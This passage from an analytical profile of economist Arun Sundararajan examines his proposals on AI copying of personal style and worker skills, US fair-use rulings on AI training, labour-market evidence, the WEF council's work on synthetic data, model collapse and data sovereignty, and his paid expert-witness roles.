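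That is plausible, but a new band also has few songs for AI to copy. In the interview, Sundararajan described systems that learn from hundreds of examples, but in the paper he and D'Auria thought a few could be enough. They also thought people who enjoy AI music might instead look for the human artists it resembles.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will invest less in skills. None of the three texts gives an estimate of how much less, and Sundararajan himself had doubted, in his 2004 piracy paper, that money is artists' main motive. The claim is more convincing for sales or surgery, since fewer people would spend a decade mastering either for its own sake. He also argued, without relying on incentives, that a person's way of working is part of who they are, and that copying it without consent takes away some of their identity.

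### A right over style or a share in the machine

Copyright covers a particular song or painting but not its style. One US court explained that Picasso could own his cubist portrait of three women, but anyone else could paint three women in the cubist manner. The economic reason, according to D'Auria and Sundararajan, is that a right over style would have given whoever wrote the first detective novel power over the whole genre. Later artists also need earlier work to build on. But the law took shape when imitation required time and talent, and nobody foresaw machines that could copy one person's style at almost no cost. D'Auria and Sundararajan suggested that it might be fair to grant a right over only the part of a style that captures an individual's creative process.

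A court would have to identify that part, and most bands' sound is a new mixture of what other bands have done. Judges have occasionally protected something close to style, though D'Auria and Sundararajan regarded such cases as exceptions. The 2013 hit "Blurred Lines" infringed a Marvin Gaye song even though, by their account, the two songs shared no melodic phrases, chord sequences, lyrics or rhythm.

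A broader rule could hurt the people it is meant to help, because a star with a large catalogue and good lawyers could use it against a new band that sounds similar. A right that covered only imitation by AI systems would avoid this. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance, but advised against including artistic style at that stage.

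In the Aspen essay, Sundararajan also considered allowing the copying and sharing the proceeds. The law would create a market in which workers own part of any system trained exclusively on their data. A surgeon could agree to wear cameras on her wrists, let a surgical robot learn from the video, and perhaps retire on the income. This extends his older idea that people should own some of the capital they work with.

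He conceded that one person's contribution to a system is hard to measure and even harder to write into a contract. If a company trains a sales assistant on the emails of two people who use the same method, removing either person's emails makes no difference, so each seems to have contributed nothing, yet removing both makes the assistant useless. The company could split the credit equally, but with 500 salespeople whose methods partly overlap, there is no obvious split. The condition that the system learn only from one worker would remove the problem, but it would exclude almost every real system, since companies usually start from a general model that has already learned from millions of people.

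The two remedies suit different workers. A band usually has no contract with whoever copies it, so it needs a right it can enforce against strangers. The sales executive has a contract with her employer, but under US copyright law the employer normally owns the emails she writes at work, so a stronger copyright in them would belong to the company. A share in the system would be more useful to her, provided she can bargain for it or the law requires it.

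### What US courts have decided

Most American lawsuits about AI training depend on fair use, the rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. In 2023, D'Auria and Sundararajan expected this last factor to be critical.

Federal trial courts ruled on fair use in three of these cases in 2025. In February, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a district court, rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a non-generative legal research tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. In June, William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria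 found for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of lost sales, but he said that developers would often lose if the evidence were better. By the end of 2025 no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The Third Circuit had heard Ross's appeal, and *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still before a trial court.

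None of these rulings gives anyone a right over a style. Alsup observed that Anthropic's models had not reproduced any one author's identifiable style for the public, and he left open whether copyright could protect such a style. Chhabria came closer to Sundararajan's concern. He thought AI-written books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed, a distinction very close to the one between the star and the unknown band.

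Style does come up in a class action by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and others. D'Auria and Sundararajan had suggested that artists might turn to trade dress, the part of trademark law that protects a distinctive look. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed trade dress claims against Midjourney to proceed, along with claims that it had used the artists' names to suggest their endorsement. He did not decide whether the claims were valid.

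Even if authors won the dispute over AI training completely, a company could still train AI on material it already owns. When Sony's researchers released "Daddy's Car" in 2016, a song that an AI system had composed in the style of the Beatles, a Sony company owned the Beatles catalogue. The sales executive's employer similarly owns her emails.

### Support agents and first jobs

The best test of whether AI can pass on skilled people's methods is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, based on what had tended to work in past conversations. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, and their messages became more like those of the best agents. The best agents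 worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The copying Sundararajan described does happen, although this assistant drew on many agents, so any one agent's stake in it is hard to work out. He was less accurate about the people who use such systems. In the Aspen essay, he expected new hires to reproduce experienced colleagues' strategies "without actually understanding or learning them". But agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their improvement when it broke down, so they had learned something.

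The researchers asked whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide, since the best agents contribute the most useful examples and gain the least. They did not set out to measure the effect on wages, so their results can't show whether the best agents lost income. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. That makes it faster to become competent, but it may also reduce the reward for being exceptional, so people could become more or less willing to learn.

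Evidence on employment raises a different problem for his plan. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in those most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The researchers suggested that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than know-how gained on the job.

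If they are right, the experienced people whose know-how Sundararajan wanted to protect were the hardest to replace, at least up to 2025, and the people losing out had just finished their education. He thinks American universities handle the step from education to a first job well, and a mid-career college would come 20 years too late to help the people now struggling with that step.

Economists dispute how much of this AI caused. Technology companies began cutting hiring in 2022 as interest rates rose, before many people used ChatGPT. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the US labour market as a whole, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in exposed Danish occupations. AI has become much more capable since these researchers collected their data, so mid-career workers may not stay as safe as they looked.

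In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) counted 37.1 million US workers in jobs highly exposed to AI and judged that 26.5 million of them were in occupations where people could mostly cope with changing jobs. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, were poorly placed to do so because of small savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local openings. Of this group, 86% were women.

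Sundararajan's bundle suits this group better than it suits a graduate looking for a first job, but people with small savings also need an income while they study. In the Brookings report, he proposed extending unemployment benefits to independent workers. States typically pay these benefits for 16 to 26 weeks. Even 26 weeks would only just cover a course as long as Laboratoria's, with nothing left for the job search afterwards.

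## Present posts, policy papers and paid expert work, 2024–2026

Sundararajan has done most of his recent work on AI governance through two institutions he helps to lead. In July 2024 he became director of NYU Stern's Fubon Center. He also co-chairs a World Economic Forum council on data with Lauren Woodman. Woodman heads USAFacts, which publishes US government statistics, and formerly ran the data science nonprofit DataKind. The council's papers have many contributors, so they are weaker evidence of his opinions than the articles he signs.

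### The Fubon Center

The center aims to raise Stern's standing in technology research and to connect scholars with people in business and government, according to NYU Stern's *Fubon Center*. The Taiwanese company Fubon Financial and its head, Stern graduate Richard Ming-Hsing Tsai, endowed the center, which leaves it less dependent on their goodwill than yearly grants would.

Much of its work is events. In March 2026 it held a roundtable on the Trump administration's sovereign wealth fund and two conferences, one on financial technology and one on interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together. In April, Sundararajan talked with Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, about leadership. NYU Stern also announced a fall series in which senior executives discuss how they manage AI.

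In his first message as director, Sundararajan (2024) wrote that the impact of technology "is not inevitable or pre-determined" but depends on the design of social, economic and political systems. This is hard to deny, at least partly, because European and American law treat platform work differently, so the same app can leave a driver with different rights in Lisbon and in Salt Lake City. But governments may still not get the result they want. For example, city rules for self-driving cars could end up favouring Uber and Lyft over drivers, as Sundararajan had feared, without any safety regulator intending it.

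In June 2025 the center held a workshop with Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the free copyright licences that Wikipedia uses, on how collective action could produce a "new social contract" for the reuse of human work by machines. Collective action might help with a difficulty in Sundararajan's plan to give workers a share in AI systems. One writer who withholds her books from an AI company has little bargaining power, because the company has millions of other texts. A million writers together could withhold enough work to matter to the company and negotiate one price for all of it, though they would still have to agree on how to divide the money.

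In May 2026 the center and the World Economic Forum held two half-day roundtables for chief executives, policymakers and academics. They debated data sovereignty and the new forms of systemic risk that generative AI and AI agents create. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through a whole system, as when a bank's collapse brings down others. If thousands of firms ran their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on the same model, one flaw could make all of them go wrong at once, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes.

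Sundararajan gives no view on AI alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on extinction risk in his Stern profile, his 2024 message or his 2025 article on synthetic data.

### What counts as synthetic data

The World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils are temporary expert groups. The one Sundararajan co-chairs has 19 members, according to the Forum's *Global Future Council on Data Frontiers*. They include people from Meta, IBM, Salesforce, Creative Commons and the University of Pretoria, so companies with a commercial interest in data rules take part in its work. He also belongs to the Forum's AI Governance Alliance. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, lists him as a former adviser to its Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative.

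Synthetic data is generated by a model or simulation to resemble real data. The council's briefing paper, the World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025), contrasts it with "organic" data, which comes from real events such as purchases or sensor readings. Simulated data comes from a model of how something behaves, such as traffic or an economy, while AI-generated data comes from systems such as language models. A hybrid dataset mixes organic and synthetic records. Sundararajan is among the first four contributors listed, who appear to be the paper's lead authors. According to a disclaimer, the paper's conclusions don't necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members.

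The council described several uses:

- A statistical office that can't release people's individual records can publish artificial ones with similar overall patterns.
- Waymo, the self-driving car company, built a digital copy of San Francisco's streets to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage.
- Lenders whose past decisions were biased against women can add artificial records to correct the imbalance.

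The driving example is stronger than the lending one. Waymo can simulate a near-miss because it already knows a lot about how cars and streets behave. A lender with records on only 20 women can generate 2,000 more, but these will contain no information beyond the 20 real records and the generator's assumptions. The council also suggested that synthetic data could reduce racial bias in predictive policing. But if officers recorded more offences in one district because they patrolled it more, synthetic records based on theirs will repeat the excess, even if the demographic groups are balanced. The council did warn that data from biased sources can perpetuate or amplify inequality.

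Artificial records that closely resemble real ones are more useful to researchers but may reveal more about real people. The council noted that privacy protection depends on the method, and that linking a dataset to outside information can expose individuals.

The paper's introduction describes synthetic data as made to mimic the statistical properties of real data, but a later section broadens the definition to include AI-generated content that people make purely for enjoyment. The council recognised that a hospital's artificial patient records and a comic AI video need different rules. However, the video may cause more problems for later AI systems, because it can end up in a training set without anyone knowing that AI made it.

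### Model collapse

Momha (2026) writes in *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* that developers are turning to synthetic data because language models are approaching the limit of the human data available online. Relying too heavily on synthetic data can cause model collapse, a deterioration in models that learn from the output of earlier models. The council also called this "model autophagy", or self-eating.

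An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital has 100 patient records, one of which shows a rare disease. A simple model estimates that 1% of patients have the disease and generates 100 artificial records, each with a 1% chance of including it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the artificial records, it will estimate the rate at 0% and never produce a case. The disease can also disappear in a later round. The chance that it has gone is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

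No step here is biased against the disease. If many hospitals did the same thing, its average share would stay at 1%, because the number of cases would rise by chance in some of them. But each chain of models tends to lose variety, because a disease that has disappeared from the data can't come back, even though one that has become more common can still decline. Larger datasets greatly slow this loss, but the rarest cases are still the most likely to disappear first.

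The hospital prevents this loss if it adds artificial records to its 100 real ones instead of replacing them, because every new model can still learn from the real case. The council therefore recommended hybrid datasets, along with methods that correct a model against the real data.

To do this, an organisation has to know which records are real. The council therefore asked developers to track provenance, meaning where data came from and what has happened to it since. It advised them to start early, because tracing data later can be costly or impossible. It also recommended watermarks, "nutrition labels" for datasets, and human oversight where the stakes are high. It called on regulators to develop standards for each sector and write different rules for different kinds of synthetic data.

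Sundararajan's signed view is close to the council's but has a sharper emphasis. In *As AI blurs the lines between real and synthetic data*, Woodman and Sundararajan (2025) called investment in traceability "perhaps the most important intervention to prioritize". They also wanted executives to treat synthetic data as a separate strategic priority rather than as part of broader AI governance. They warned that the damage could be subtler than the collapse of a language model. For instance, a computer vision system might get worse after learning from AI-generated videos with unrealistic lighting or movement.

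Traceability is a sensible priority for a company that controls its own data. It helps much less with data from the open web, where people who post AI-generated text may have no reason to label it. Like Sundararajan's earlier plan for regulating platforms, it also depends heavily on honest record-keeping. I am less convinced by the case for separate governance. The people who choose an AI system's training data also decide how much of it should be synthetic, and two oversight groups might each leave that decision to the other.

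### Data sovereignty beyond location

Data sovereignty means control by a state, group or person over data and the systems that hold and process it, though its exact meaning is disputed. In *Data Sovereignty in Practice* (World Economic Forum, September 2026), the council argued that keeping data inside a country's borders, known as localisation, can't deliver sovereignty alone. It said legal authority also has to match technical control over storage, computing, AI models and the identity systems that determine who can log in.

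A German hospital that rents space in an American company's Frankfurt data centre illustrates the difference. The example is invented.

| Layer | What the hospital has | How the supplier could keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Patient records in Frankfurt | It holds the encryption keys |
| Computing | Processing in the same building | It can suspend the service |
| Models | AI that reads scans | It can change or withdraw the model |
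| Identity | Accounts for doctors and nurses | It can lock them out |

The hospital would satisfy a localisation rule but still depend on the supplier at every layer. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

This is currently disputed in Europe. Every large US cloud company has introduced a "sovereign cloud" service there since 2020, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The companies promise that customers' data will mostly stay in Europe and that they will handle it by EU standards. Critics call this "sovereignty washing" because they think it gives European regulators no meaningful control. Buyers of these services need a way to verify sovereignty, and the council's paper covers this as well as how to build it.

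Localisation can also make a country more vulnerable, because a country that keeps every copy of its data at home could lose everything in one attack. Nighat Nighat of India's Aapti Institute recounted in Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* that drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, and that airports came to a standstill and a stock market closed. A data embassy, a facility abroad where a state stores data under its own law, reduces that risk. But Nighat warned that countries in the Global South could end up with a familiar dependence presented as sovereignty.

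The council wanted to balance legitimate control with "trusted interdependence" rather than call for self-sufficiency. This is realistic, since few countries could supply their own cloud services and advanced AI models. The difficulty is trust, because a foreign supplier may be reliable for years and then become a threat when its government falls out with the customer's, which is when the customer most needs the service.

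Technical control, even with better encryption, also doesn't settle who should have authority. The council acknowledged that governments, individuals and Indigenous groups define sovereignty differently. A state could control all four layers and still give an Indigenous people no say over its members' health records. Sundararajan lists AI and data sovereignty among his research interests, but these arguments are the council's.

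### Expert witness and consulting work

Technology companies and the US federal government have retained Sundararajan as an expert witness, according to Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy. He has testified in depositions. Analysis Group, another consultancy, also offers him as an expert on platforms, competition policy and the valuation of digital businesses. Neither firm's profile of him names a client or a case.

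According to NYU Stern, Sundararajan works for technology companies, including on litigation, and advises executives and boards on AI governance. The organisations he advises include Walmart, and he occasionally invests in start-ups. Cornerstone Research says his board, advisory and consulting work is for companies ranging from early-stage start-ups to the Fortune 100.

None of this shows that payment from clients changed his opinions. A party to a lawsuit usually looks for an expert whose existing views help its case, so payment can affect which views a court hears without changing the expert's mind. The prospect of future work is a subtler problem because it gives any academic a reason not to antagonise likely clients. Working for both industry and government makes him less dependent on either, but it doesn't prove balance, since neither profile shows how much of his work is for each.

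His published positions don't all favor the same commercial interest. The right over personal style that he and Giuseppina D'Auria suggested could cost AI developers money, but his plan to let platforms enforce rules with data they keep was more favorable to the platforms.

His disclosures vary. In the Brookings report he named Freddie Mac as a funder of earlier research, and the Carnegie Council lists the company among the organisations he has served as a board member or adviser. The article with Woodman identifies him by his Stern post and cites a paper on synthetic data from the council the two of them chair, but its text doesn't mention that they chair it. US federal court rules generally require a retained expert's report to state the expert's pay and list their testimony from the previous four years, but the parties often exchange these reports without making them public. Readers of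 his work on competition policy or AI copyright would benefit most from knowing whether he had a client with a stake in the question when he wrote it.
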